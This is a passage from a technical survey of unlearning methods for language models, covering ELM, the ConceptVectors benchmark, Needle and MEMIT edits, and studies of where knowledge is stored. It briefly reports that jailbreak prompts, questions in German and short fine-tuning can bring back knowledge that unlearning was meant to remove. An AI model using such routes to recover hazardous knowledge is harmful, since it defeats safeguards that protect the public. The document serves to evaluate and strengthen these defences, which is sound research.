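$$P^*(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The exponent η controls the strength of the change, and setting it to zero returns the original model. The idea comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique for steering image generators. In training, the formula applies to one token at a time, which only approximates the version for whole passages:

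$$p^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p_{ref}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p_{ref}(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{p_{ref}(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Taking logarithms shows how close this is to *Who's Harry Potter?*:

$$\log p^* = \log p_{ref} - \eta\,(\log p_{expert} - \log p_{novice}) + \text{constant}$$

ELM's formula uses the expert prompt in place of the reinforced model and η in place of α, and it has no ReLU. It therefore also raises the scores of tokens that the novice prompt favours, while Eldan and Russinovich's formula can only lower scores.

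The formula targets expert knowledge of a concept rather than everything the model knows about it. If even a novice would know that Harry Potter is a wizard, "wizard" is about equally probable after both prompts, so the ratio is close to 1 and the token's target probability stays roughly the same. This seems right for bioweapons, where common knowledge does little harm, but less suitable for a request to delete everything about Harry Potter. The formula also assumes that the model can imitate a novice convincingly, even though the same weights hold all the expert's knowledge.

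### Three possible next words

Suppose the text so far is "Harry Potter's two best friends are" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. "Ron" would reveal knowledge of the books, "both" is an ordinary way to continue the sentence, and "Tom" is an invented name. The probabilities below are made up.

| Next token | Original | After expert prompt | After novice prompt | Novice ÷ expert | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 |
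|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| both | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Tom | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

With η = 1, multiplying each original probability by its ratio gives 0.15, 1.00 and 0.60. Dividing these by their sum, 1.75, gives the targets. "Ron" falls from 60% to about 9%, and "both" becomes the most probable token.

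Setting η = 2 squares the ratios to 0.0625, 11.1 and 36. "Ron" falls to about half a percent, and "Tom" overtakes "both" because its ratio is higher, even though the original model gave "Tom" only a third as much probability as "both". A larger η therefore suppresses "Ron" further, but it also shifts the choice among the remaining tokens away from the most natural continuations.

Gandikota and colleagues settled on η = 500, which is so high that the original probabilities hardly matter. Suppose one token's ratio of novice-prompt to expert-prompt probability is just 3% higher than another's. Raised to the power of 500, that difference becomes a factor of about 2.6 million, so the token gets the higher target probability even if the original model gave it a millionth of the other's probability. Nearly all of the target probability then falls on the token with the highest ratio. In practice,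 ELM comes close to relabelling each position with a single, possibly strange, new token, as Eldan and Russinovich did with their single-token labels.

In the example, with η = 1, ELM changes each score in proportion to the target probability minus the current one, which is −0.51 for "Ron", +0.27 for "both" and +0.24 for "Tom". These changes shrink to zero as the model reaches the target, whereas gradient ascent would push "Ron" down harder as it became less likely. ELM's target depends only on the preceding words, so it stays the same whichever word comes next in the text.

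### The erase, retain and fluency losses

The erase loss trains the model to reproduce the target distribution on the forget set, without either prompt in front of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{erase} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p^*(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. ELM's retain loss has the same form, but it uses the retain set and replaces $p^*$ with the original model's predictions, $p_{ref}$, so it only trains the model to keep those predictions. The retain term in gradient difference instead trains on the actual next word in the retain texts, so it can teach the model something new about them.

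Training includes a fluency loss because a model that has learned to avoid expert vocabulary may produce nonsense when prompted about the subject. The researchers take a prompt from the forget set, add a standard remark proposing a change of topic, and let the original model continue, steered by the same expert-novice ratio. They then train the new model on the continuation, computing the loss only on the generated tokens so that the model doesn't relearn the prompt.

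The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, with weights $\lambda_1$ for erasing, $\lambda_2$ for retaining and $\lambda_3$ for fluency.

Training doesn't change the original weights directly. It uses low-rank adapters, which add to a weight matrix $W_0$ the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Gandikota and colleagues use rank 4, so $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has about 33,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix itself. They attach adapters to layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, after finding that editing early layers erased more than editing later ones.

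Because of the fluency loss, the edited model doesn't quite behave as if it had never been trained on the subject. When the researchers asked it how two families of viruses differ in ways that matter for vaccine development, it produced a reply saying that the topic sounded dangerous and suggesting a conversation about alpha dogs. The reply is more fluent than gibberish, but it is close to a refusal, and a user could easily tell that something had been removed.

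*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) tells the original model in a prompt that it has unlearned Harry Potter and should respond as if it had never known about him. It then trains a second copy to reproduce the resulting token scores without the prompt. The training data for Harry Potter are 100 questions, with no answers or passages from the books, and the loss covers only the tokens that the prompted model scores highest. After training, words such as "Unfortunately" get the highest scores. DUET copies how the model acts when told to be ignorant, whereas ELM uses the difference between two roles to work out which words depend on expertise. Prompting a model to pretend ignorance has limits as a guide to forgetting. When Lynch and colleagues told the original Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, its familiarity score fell, but by less than after Eldan and Russinovich's training.

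### Results on biology, cybersecurity and Harry Potter

Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM mainly on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. To assess fluency, they had the edited model write about the erased subject and measured how badly another language model predicted the text, so lower scores suggest more natural writing. They mainly compared ELM with RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors for the target towards random values, and RepNoise, which combines gradient ascent with noise in those vectors.

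| Model and method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B, original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| RepNoise | 54.7 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 4.9 |
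| ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 4.5 |

ELM lowered Zephyr's accuracy on biology questions 88% of the way from its original level to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its MMLU score by about two points. RMU nearly matched ELM on everything except fluency. But on Llama3-8B, ELM did far better than the other two methods. ELM also worked on much larger models, reducing biology accuracy from 82.7% to 33.1% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 82.4% to 33.7% in Llama3-70B, while MMLU fell by about two and a half points in each.

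The difference between the two smaller models may come from how RMU was tuned. For Zephyr, Gandikota and colleagues downloaded a model that RMU's own developers had tuned, but for Llama they had to tune RMU themselves. Their RMU version of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the chat model, still scored 46.2% on biology. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, trained RMU on the same model and reached 26%, compared with 24% for ELM, and both methods scored 59% on MMLU. This suggests that much of ELM's lead over RMU on Llama came from poor settings for RMU. In Che and colleagues' tests, ELM still did better on MT-Bench, which rates long written answers out of 10, scoring 7.6 compared with 6.8 for RMU.

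For Harry Potter, the researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model that Eldan and Russinovich had edited, and expanded Lynch and colleagues' two-option questions to four options. The original model answered 66.4% correctly, the *Who's Harry Potter?* model 58.6%, the RMU model 51.0% and the ELM model 38.3%. ELM thus lowered accuracy about two-thirds of the way to chance (25%), and Eldan and Russinovich's method about a fifth of the way. ELM also preserved more general knowledge than Eldan and Russinovich's method, scoring 45.3% on MMLU compared with 43.1%. The RMU result is again doubtful, because it comes from a search over 18 combinations of settings, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might change it. They also trained RMU on different Harry Potter text, because it did much worse on the text they used for ELM.

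### Which parts of ELM do the work

The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, are at least as informative as the comparisons with other methods. All of these results are for Zephyr-7B.

| Version | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
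| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random targets in the erase loss | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random targets in the erase loss, random text in the fluency loss | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

Without the retain loss, the model falls to chance level on MMLU as well as on the target, and its MT-Bench score drops from 7.1 to 1.2. The expert and novice prompts, which are meant to determine what belongs to the concept, don't confine the damage to it on their own, because the erase loss compares predictions only on the forget passages and has no term that penalises changes elsewhere. The retain set therefore helps to set the boundary of the concept, much as it does in text-based unlearning. The retain loss doesn't need a heavy weight, though. On Llama3-8B, raising its weight $\lambda_2$ from 0 to 0.5 brought MMLU from 24% back to 61%.

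The random targets test whether the expert-novice comparison matters. It clearly does for biology, where random targets left accuracy at 57.9%. For cybersecurity, they lowered accuracy to 28.7%, almost as far as the full method did, so the comparison seems to add little forgetting. Perhaps disrupting the early layers on cybersecurity text is enough to make the model fail those questions. The original model also scored only about 19 points above chance on cybersecurity, so there was less to erase.

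Without the fluency loss, the model forgot slightly more but wrote very poor text about the target. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, however, removing this loss hardly changed the fluency score. The score can be misleading because repetition is easy to predict, so another model can rate repetitive text as fluent. The version with random targets and random text scored better than full ELM, even though its printed example is one meaningless word repeated with different numbers.

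The thin adapters also protect other knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the layers directly, biology accuracy fell to 25.4%, slightly lower than with adapters, but MMLU fell to 45.2% and MT-Bench to 3.4. At least part of ELM's low collateral damage therefore comes from limiting how much training can change the model. A text-based loss could use the same adapters, so a fair comparison would use them for both methods.

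### How far the results support concept-level targets

The training passages are ordinary prose and the erase loss includes no multiple-choice task, so testing with four-option questions already changes the format. ELM's unlearning carries over well to this new format, while that of *Who's Harry Potter?* mostly does not, even though both methods build their targets from similar comparisons. Gandikota and colleagues did not test several wordings of the same question, but other researchers have since done so.

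A low multiple-choice score can also mean that the edited model handles any question badly when the subject comes up. The model's habit of changing the topic can't be the main cause, because accuracy was just as low after training without the fluency loss. Gandikota and colleagues did find that text about the target produces unusual internal vectors in the early layers, although the size of these vectors returns to normal in the middle layers. They also trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answers from the model's internal vectors, but these did little better than guessing at every layer.

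That still doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights. When the researchers retrained the edited Zephyr on the forget texts, its biology accuracy rose to 42.2%, though the texts may have taught it some of the material again. Che and colleagues report that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

The main experiments do not compare ELM with gradient ascent or NPO, so they cannot show that its target is better than a text-based one. RepNoise includes some gradient ascent, but combines it with other changes. Che and colleagues partly fill this gap by applying gradient difference and ELM to Llama3-8B-Instruct. They used the same 1,600 biology passages for both methods and chose the checkpoint of each with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Gradient difference reduced biology accuracy to 25%, one point above ELM. But it scored 52%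 on MMLU, compared with ELM's 59%, and only 1.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.6. Che and colleagues describe its output as often lacking basic fluency. Training on prose therefore reduced multiple-choice accuracy about as much with the text-based method as with ELM, but only ELM left a usable model. ELM's lead author also co-wrote this comparison, so it is not fully independent.

NPO can be compared with ELM only roughly, across separate experiments. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), NPO lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity accuracy to 33.1% and left its MMLU accuracy at 53.1%. Gradient difference lowered cybersecurity accuracy further, to 26.2%, but left MMLU at only 48.6%. ELM's scores of 27.2% on cybersecurity and 56.6% on MMLU look better than either, but the settings and training data differ, and three or four points on MMLU could come from tuning. Like Che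 and colleagues' results, these figures suggest that ELM does less damage at a similar or greater level of forgetting.

MMLU averages over many subjects, so it can hide losses in those close to the target. Gandikota and colleagues found that both ELM and RMU had lost accuracy on the MMLU subjects nearest to the erased ones, and they list this among ELM's limitations. ELM's formula makes some such loss likely, since an expert in bioweapons also knows more virology than a novice. Gandikota and colleagues suggest "expert in biology" as a possible alternative to the novice prompt, which should in principle cancel out the knowledge the two experts share and leave only what is specific to weapons.

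## Finding and editing concept vectors in MLP weights

ELM uses the model's predictions to decide what belongs to a concept, and training then changes whichever of the adapted weights reduce the loss. A more direct approach is to search for the weights that store the concept and damage them. Hong and colleagues built the ConceptVectors benchmark around this idea. It consists of 285 vectors from the MLP layers of two language models, and each vector seems to hold part of one concept. Researchers can use it to compare how unlearning changes a model's answers with how it changes the weights behind them.

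### What a value vector promotes

Each value vector $v_j$ in an MLP layer enters the residual stream multiplied by a coefficient $m_j$, the strength with which the matching key responds to the current input. Write $x$ for the running vector and $e_w$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token $w$. If the model read out its prediction straight after adding a single value vector, the probability of $w$ would be

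$$p(w \mid x + m_j v_j) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_j\, e_w \cdot v_j)$$

The product $e_w \cdot v_j$ depends only on the weights, so it can be computed without running any text through the model. Computing it for every token and sorting the results gives the vector's vocabulary projection, a ranking of tokens by how strongly the vector promotes them. The coefficient scales the vector's effect for a given input. If a vector gives "wand" a score of 0.5 and "the" a score of 0, a coefficient of 2.5 multiplies the probability of "wand" relative to "the" by about 3.5, while a coefficient of zero leaves it unchanged.

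To check whether these rankings are meaningful, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to mark any pattern shared by at least four of the 30 top tokens of randomly chosen value vectors. One vector, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size, so people find some patterns even in noise. The output of a whole layer was much harder to interpret, with only 12% of its top tokens fitting a pattern once the students left out punctuation and common function words.

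The projection also shows only a vector's direct effect on the output. If the vector is in a middle layer, many later layers can respond to it in ways that the ranking doesn't show. A clear list of tokens therefore suggests that a vector stores a concept, but researchers have to change the vector to find out whether the model uses it.

### Building the ConceptVectors benchmark

Hong and colleagues searched LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B for concept vectors. Both models have 11,008 value vectors in each of their 32 layers, or 352,256 candidates per model, which is too many to read by hand. The researchers first ranked the vectors in each layer by their average score across the vocabulary and dropped 30% of them. This is an odd filter, because raising every token's score by the same amount changes no probabilities. They then had GPT-4 rate, from 0 to 1, how clearly each remaining vector's top 200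 tokens belonged to one specialised topic, reviewed the vectors that scored above 0.85, and kept those that expressed a specific concept. They took vectors only from the middle and upper layers, since those in early layers tended to promote general topics, such as Italian culture, or grammatical categories, such as plural verbs.

This left 130 vectors in LLaMA, about one in 2,700, and 245 in OLMo. LLaMA's vector for Harry Potter is number 10,513 in layer 20, and its top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". The researchers found similar vectors in newer and larger models, although the one they list for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 mixes "potter" and "Ron" with "rune", "soul" and "station".

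GPT-4 also wrote ten simple questions about each concept, such as "Who is the author of the Harry Potter book series?" For text completion, the researchers took up to ten paragraphs from the concept's Wikipedia article and gave the model the first half of each. They used the model's output before unlearning as the reference for each question or paragraph, rather than writing correct answers.

The last step tested whether each vector affects what the model writes about its concept. Hong and colleagues added random noise to the vector, left every other weight alone, and asked the model questions about the concept and about five others. They kept the vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept substantially more than the answers about the other five. This removed 19% of the LLaMA candidates and 27% of the OLMo candidates, leaving 105 in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo. The remaining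 vectors cover countries, sports, brands, technologies, people, and sensitive subjects such as heroin and Nazism.

### Needle and MEMIT

Needle, the simplest edit in the comparison, repeats the noise test as an unlearning method. It replaces the concept vector $v$ with

$$v + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.1)$$

where each entry of $\varepsilon$ is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1. Hong and colleagues call it an oracle because it receives the location of the vector in advance. One of their appendices adds that the main experiments combined the noise with gradient ascent, which forgot somewhat more than either did alone.

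The noise is about five times as long as the concept vector it is meant to damage. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the random vector has a length of about 6.4, while the reported distances and angles imply that the original concept vectors were about 1.3 long on average. When a question mentions Harry Potter, the matching key should still respond about as strongly as before, and the layer then adds a large random vector to the stream. Needle therefore disrupts the model's processing of the concept as well as removing what the vector held.

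MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) makes smaller changes to many more vectors. It was designed to rewrite facts, such as which football team Lionel Messi plays for. Given a triplet, MEMIT finds the pattern of coefficients that the subject's name produces in an MLP layer. It then computes the output the layer would need for the model to give a new object, and changes the layer's output matrix so that the pattern produces this output. It uses statistics from a large body of other text to limit the effect on other subjects. For a single fact in a single layer, this adds a multiple of one correction vector to every value vector, with larger multiples for the vectors that respond most distinctively to the name.

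To use MEMIT for unlearning, Hong and colleagues collected an average of 47 facts per concept from Wikidata, a public database of subject-relation-object triplets. The "empty response" version replaces each fact's object with a meaningless dummy, so the author of Harry Potter becomes "dummy" instead of J.K. Rowling. The "max entropy" version keeps the original object but edits the layers so that the predictions read from the model's internal vectors spread over many tokens instead of favouring "Rowling". Both versions edit four layers, up to and including the one with the concept vector, so MEMIT also benefits from information about the vector's location. In total, it changes about 44,000 value vectors per concept.

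The text-based methods trained the model on the concept's Wikipedia article or on the model's own continuations of that article. In most cases they could change any weight in the model.

### What happened to the vectors and the answers

Hong and colleagues compared each vector's 200 top tokens before and after unlearning using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. They compared answers using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. A BLEU score of 1 means that the model answers exactly as it did before. The results for LLaMA were:

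| Method | Token overlap | Distance the vector moved | BLEU, target questions (lower is better) | BLEU, unrelated questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.008 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.006 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with a retain term, MLP output weights only | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
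| MEMIT, empty response | 0.725 | 0.398 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, max entropy | 0.813 | 0.266 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 6.533 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Text-based training left the concept vectors almost untouched. Gradient ascent moved them by about 0.3% of their length, and about 199 of the 200 top tokens stayed the same. Restricting NPO to the MLP output matrices, which contain the vectors, made little difference. Yet these methods drastically changed the model's answers, and they changed answers to unrelated questions nearly as much as answers about the target concept.

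Needle, by contrast, erased most of the vector's token list and left answers to unrelated questions almost word for word the same, but answers about the target still overlapped considerably with the originals. Hong and colleagues attribute this to other weights that also store the concept, which seems likely, since Needle changes less than a thousandth of a percent of the model. In OLMo, Needle lowered BLEU on target questions further, to 0.331, but BLEU on unrelated questions also fell, to 0.786.

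MEMIT offers the more practical comparison, because it suppressed the target more and preserved unrelated answers better than any text-based method. In OLMo, both versions again preserved unrelated answers better than the text-based methods, but only the max entropy version suppressed the target more than gradient ascent, and only slightly (0.053 compared with 0.056). MEMIT also had the advantage of receiving a list of facts where gradient ascent received an encyclopedia article, and Yamashita and colleagues' experiments showed how much the choice of texts can matter. Another advantage was that it was given the layers to edit.

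### How text-based training changes answers without changing the vectors

If the stored vectors stay the same, the change in behaviour must come from how the model uses them. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou et al., 2024) tested this with ten concepts from the benchmark for each model. After applying DPO or gradient difference, the researchers restored one kind of component at a time, five layers at once. A recovery score of 1 means that the model's token scores match the original model's again.

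Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the attention outputs in the later layers raised the score above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other. Restoring the MLP coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. The training had mainly changed which vectors the model uses near the output.

This fits the suspicion that sequence-likelihood objectives tend to block an answer late in the network instead of removing the knowledge behind it. But the restored coefficients came from the original model, which had already recalled the answer before its last layers. The experiment therefore shows that the value vectors still work when something activates them, but not whether the unlearned model could activate them by itself.

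Hong and colleagues measured the coefficients of ten concept vectors while LLaMA answered questions. The average was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO, so the unlearned models still used the vectors, though less. Jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's training, raised the averages again. One automated attack raised them to 3.51 after gradient difference and 2.92 after DPO. After gradient difference, the model replied that Harry Potter attends "Watford Boarding School for Magical Children", but with a jailbreak prompt it named Hogwarts again. The automated attack also raised the average in the original model, to 4.02, so part of the rise does not come from undoing unlearning. One of the handwritten prompts also mentions the concept's name an extra time, because it tells the model that it knows everything about the concept.

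Asking the questions in German had the opposite effect, lowering the original model's average from 2.50 to 1.51. Hong and colleagues call this a low-resource language attack, although German is common on the internet. If German questions retrieve the same facts partly through other vectors, editing a vector found through its English tokens could leave some of the knowledge available in German.

Damaging the vector itself protected better against jailbreaks. On the same ten concepts, Needle kept unrelated BLEU at 0.7 to 0.8 while target BLEU stayed at or below 0.05 under four handwritten attacks. When the other methods retained as much unrelated knowledge, their target scores were more than 0.4 higher in LLaMA. These concepts were favourable cases, since the researchers had picked vectors that held more of their concept than the benchmark's average vector.

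### Changes in wording

BLEU measures how closely a model's answer matches the wording of its old answer, not whether the model knows the fact. The original LLaMA answered "Mario's brother is named Luigi," so a model that replied only "Luigi" would be correct but score close to zero. Gradient ascent's score of 0.169 on unrelated questions therefore shows that the model had changed how it wrote about almost everything, but it doesn't show how many unrelated facts the model had lost.

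The target score can also overstate how much knowledge is left. Asked what Amazon calls the smart speaker that houses Alexa, the model trained with gradient difference repeated most of its sentence from before unlearning but ended with "Amazon Evi" instead of "Amazon Echo". Needle's model also repeated the sentence but ended in a fragment. Both answers share most of their words with the reference but lack "Echo", the word that answers the question. Needle's target score of 0.532 may therefore be too high.

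Many of Needle's answers are also gibberish. Asked which school Harry Potter attends, the edited model produced "Harry Pot" and a string of stray letters. Asked for the three Deathly Hallows, it repeated the letter "R" dozens of times. We might expect such output from a large random vector entering the stream whenever the concept comes up. The gibberish makes the low scores under jailbreak harder to interpret, because a model that can't write a sentence about Harry Potter will fail every open question, even if its weights still encode the answer. A multiple-choice test would help, since the model would only have to produce one letter, but Hong and colleagues tested only free-form answers and completions.

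### Selected concepts and shared vectors

The benchmark also favours Needle by construction. A vector was included only if noise of the same size changed the model's answers about its concept while largely sparing its other answers, with a gap in BLEU of more than 0.2. This test used the same kind of questions as the final evaluation, so some of Needle's selectivity was guaranteed in advance. The results also don't show how many concepts a developer could remove this way. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for concepts with easily identified vectors, and that other concepts may have no such vector. They argue that a method that can't erase these easy cases has clearly not erased the knowledge.

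That argument is reasonable as a minimum standard for text-based methods, but it gives much less support to vector editing as a general technique. A model is unlikely to have a separate vector for someone who asks a company to delete their personal data, and Hong and colleagues note that models may store rarer knowledge in subtler ways.

Even a vector with a clear theme can hold more than one concept. The students in Geva and colleagues' study found an average of 1.1 concepts per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in another model. The OLMo vector for heroin also promotes "cocaine", "prostitution" and "gang", and the one for opioids promotes "heroin" and "morphine". Damaging either could affect the model's knowledge of the other drug, or of crime and pain relief. The score of 0.947 might not reflect this damage, because the unrelated questions came from five other concepts that did not have to be close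 to the target. Sparse features are one attempt to deal with shared vectors. They split a layer's weights into directions that more often stand for a single idea.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found reasons to doubt that the weights that store knowledge are the best ones to edit. The rationale for editing a concept vector is that it changes those weights. The paper used causal tracing, which MEMIT's developers had relied on to choose which layers to edit. This technique adds noise to the subject's name until the model can no longer answer, then copies in internal vectors from a clean run, one group of layers at a time. The layers that restore the answer are the ones that carry the fact.

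Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Edits did not work best at the layers with the strongest tracing results, which suggests that where a fact is stored does not determine where to edit it. With ROME, a forerunner of MEMIT that edits one layer, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At the default layer, edits were slightly less successful when tracing results were stronger. Tracing was also nearly useless for choosing a layer when the goal was to erase facts instead of replacing them. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes.

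This result doesn't carry over directly to concept vectors. Hase and colleagues worked with whole layers and causal tracing, not with single vectors and their vocabulary projections. They also counted an edit as successful if it changed the probability of an answer. An edit elsewhere in the model can pass that test by overriding the fact without removing it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, came closer by experimenting on value vectors. Since nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact, they decided the location themselves:

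1. They fine-tuned a model on the TOFU authors it was supposed to keep.
2. They taught it the authors it would later have to forget, while allowing changes to only a random 10% of the value vectors.
3. They applied unlearning either to those vectors or to a different random 10%.

Knowing the true location made no significant difference. With NPO on Llama 3.1, a score that combines forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. The pattern held for four unlearning methods and two models. The researchers also trained the MLP outputs to match those of the model from step 1, and changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones.

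When the updates went to the wrong vectors, however, the vectors that had stored the forget set did not change, but the model's outputs suggested as much forgetting as when the updates went to the right ones. This is strong evidence that a developer can change a model's answers without finding the right vectors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge was equally hard to recover in both cases.

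Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LACUNA*. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and confined the details of each group of people to its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. After unlearning, they scored how well the size and direction of each weight's change identified the weights that held the targeted details, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model, with email addresses as the target, SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored 0.515. Two methods that try to find the relevant parts of the model before editing did no better, including AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT. Gradient difference scored 0.915 when the researchers restricted it to the weights that held the details.

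They then tested relearning by fine-tuning each unlearned model on details of other people and asking for the forgotten details up to 200 times. The model edited at the true location leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO leaked more, and the two localising methods leaked large parts of the forget set. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery equally well. Precise editing therefore seems to make at least some kinds of data harder to recover, even where it makes little difference to ordinary answers. The most robust method in this experiment also used a sequence-likelihood objective, which suggests that the choice of which weights to edit can matter as much as the choice of loss.

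In both studies, the researchers put the knowledge in a known place, but pretraining may spread a concept much more widely. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that locating knowledge may not always be realistic. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) studied facts that models had learned through ordinary training, such as which sport an athlete plays, and found that robustness depended strongly on how the researchers had located the weights to train. They distinguish the MLP layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer. They hypothesize that editing the lookup is safer, because an edit at the extraction stage leaves the fact in the residual stream, where another kind of prompt might still reach it.

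### Whether internal measures predict behaviour

Token overlap poorly predicts how a model will answer ordinary questions. In LLaMA, the method that changed the vectors most left the model's answers about the target most recognisable, while gradient ascent barely changed the vectors but completely changed the answers. Overlap predicts resistance to attack somewhat better. When Hong and colleagues varied the strength of Needle and MEMIT, models with less overlap generally recovered less knowledge under jailbreak prompts, with exceptions for the weakest MEMIT edits in LLaMA. They could not check this for the text-based methods, which never lowered the overlap enough.

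Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose an internal measure that doesn't depend on finding a particular vector. To compute their Unlearning Depth Score, they run the same question and answer through the original model, the unlearned model, and a model retrained without the forget set. They copy the retrained model's internal vectors at layer $l$ into the original model, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and record the drop in the answer's log-probability as $\Delta_l^{ret}$. A large drop means the original model has knowledge at that layer that the retrained model lacks. They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's vectors to get $\Delta_l^{unl}$.

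If unlearning removed the knowledge, the two drops should be about equal. If the knowledge is still there, the original model can read it from the copied vectors, and the second drop should be close to zero. The score averages the ratio of the two over the layers where the first drop exceeds 0.05, with more weight on layers where it is larger:

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{ret} \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{unl} / \Delta_l^{ret},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{ret}}$$

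The clip function keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means no more of it is left than in the retrained model.

One example shows why reading vectors through the vocabulary can mislead. A model trained with DPO to refuse questions about TOFU authors was tested on the answer "historical fiction". The logit lens, which multiplies the model's running vector by the output matrix, gave an erasure score of 0.801, suggesting that most of the knowledge was gone. The Unlearning Depth Score was only 0.209. At layer 13, copying vectors from the retrained model into the original model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while copying them from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.299, so only 23% of the knowledge was gone. Training had apparently shifted the internal vectors into a form that the original model's later layers could decode but the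 output matrix couldn't. A changed token list, like the ones MEMIT produces, is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was erased than an unchanged list is that it survived.

Lee, Kim and Jo compared their score with 19 other measures, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a tenth of the TOFU authors. When comparing a model trained on those authors with one that wasn't, the score ranked the pair correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the logit lens and 70.7% for the probability of reworded answers. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the two kinds of model. Among the configurations that did best on the usual measures, NPO scored 0.619, gradient difference 0.515 and ordinary refusal tuning 0.251. All three fell below the threshold, so much of the knowledge was still readable inside the model.

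The score also stayed fairly stable when the researchers compressed the weights or fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass. They take this as a sign that the score can predict robust erasure, but they did not directly test whether it accurately predicts how many answers will return. The score also depends on how the model processes one wording of each question and answer, so a multiple-choice question might still bring back a fact with a high score. None of the eight unlearning methods in the study edits concept vectors, so the study does not show how deep Needle's or MEMIT's erasure would be by this measure.

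## Removing interpretable features from weights and embeddings

Damaging a whole concept vector also damages whatever else it encodes, and other vectors may still promote the concept. Three recent methods therefore work with features, directions that each tend to represent one recognisable idea. PISCES removes features from the MLP weights, CRISP trains the model to stop activating them, and EMBER subtracts them from the token embeddings.

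### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

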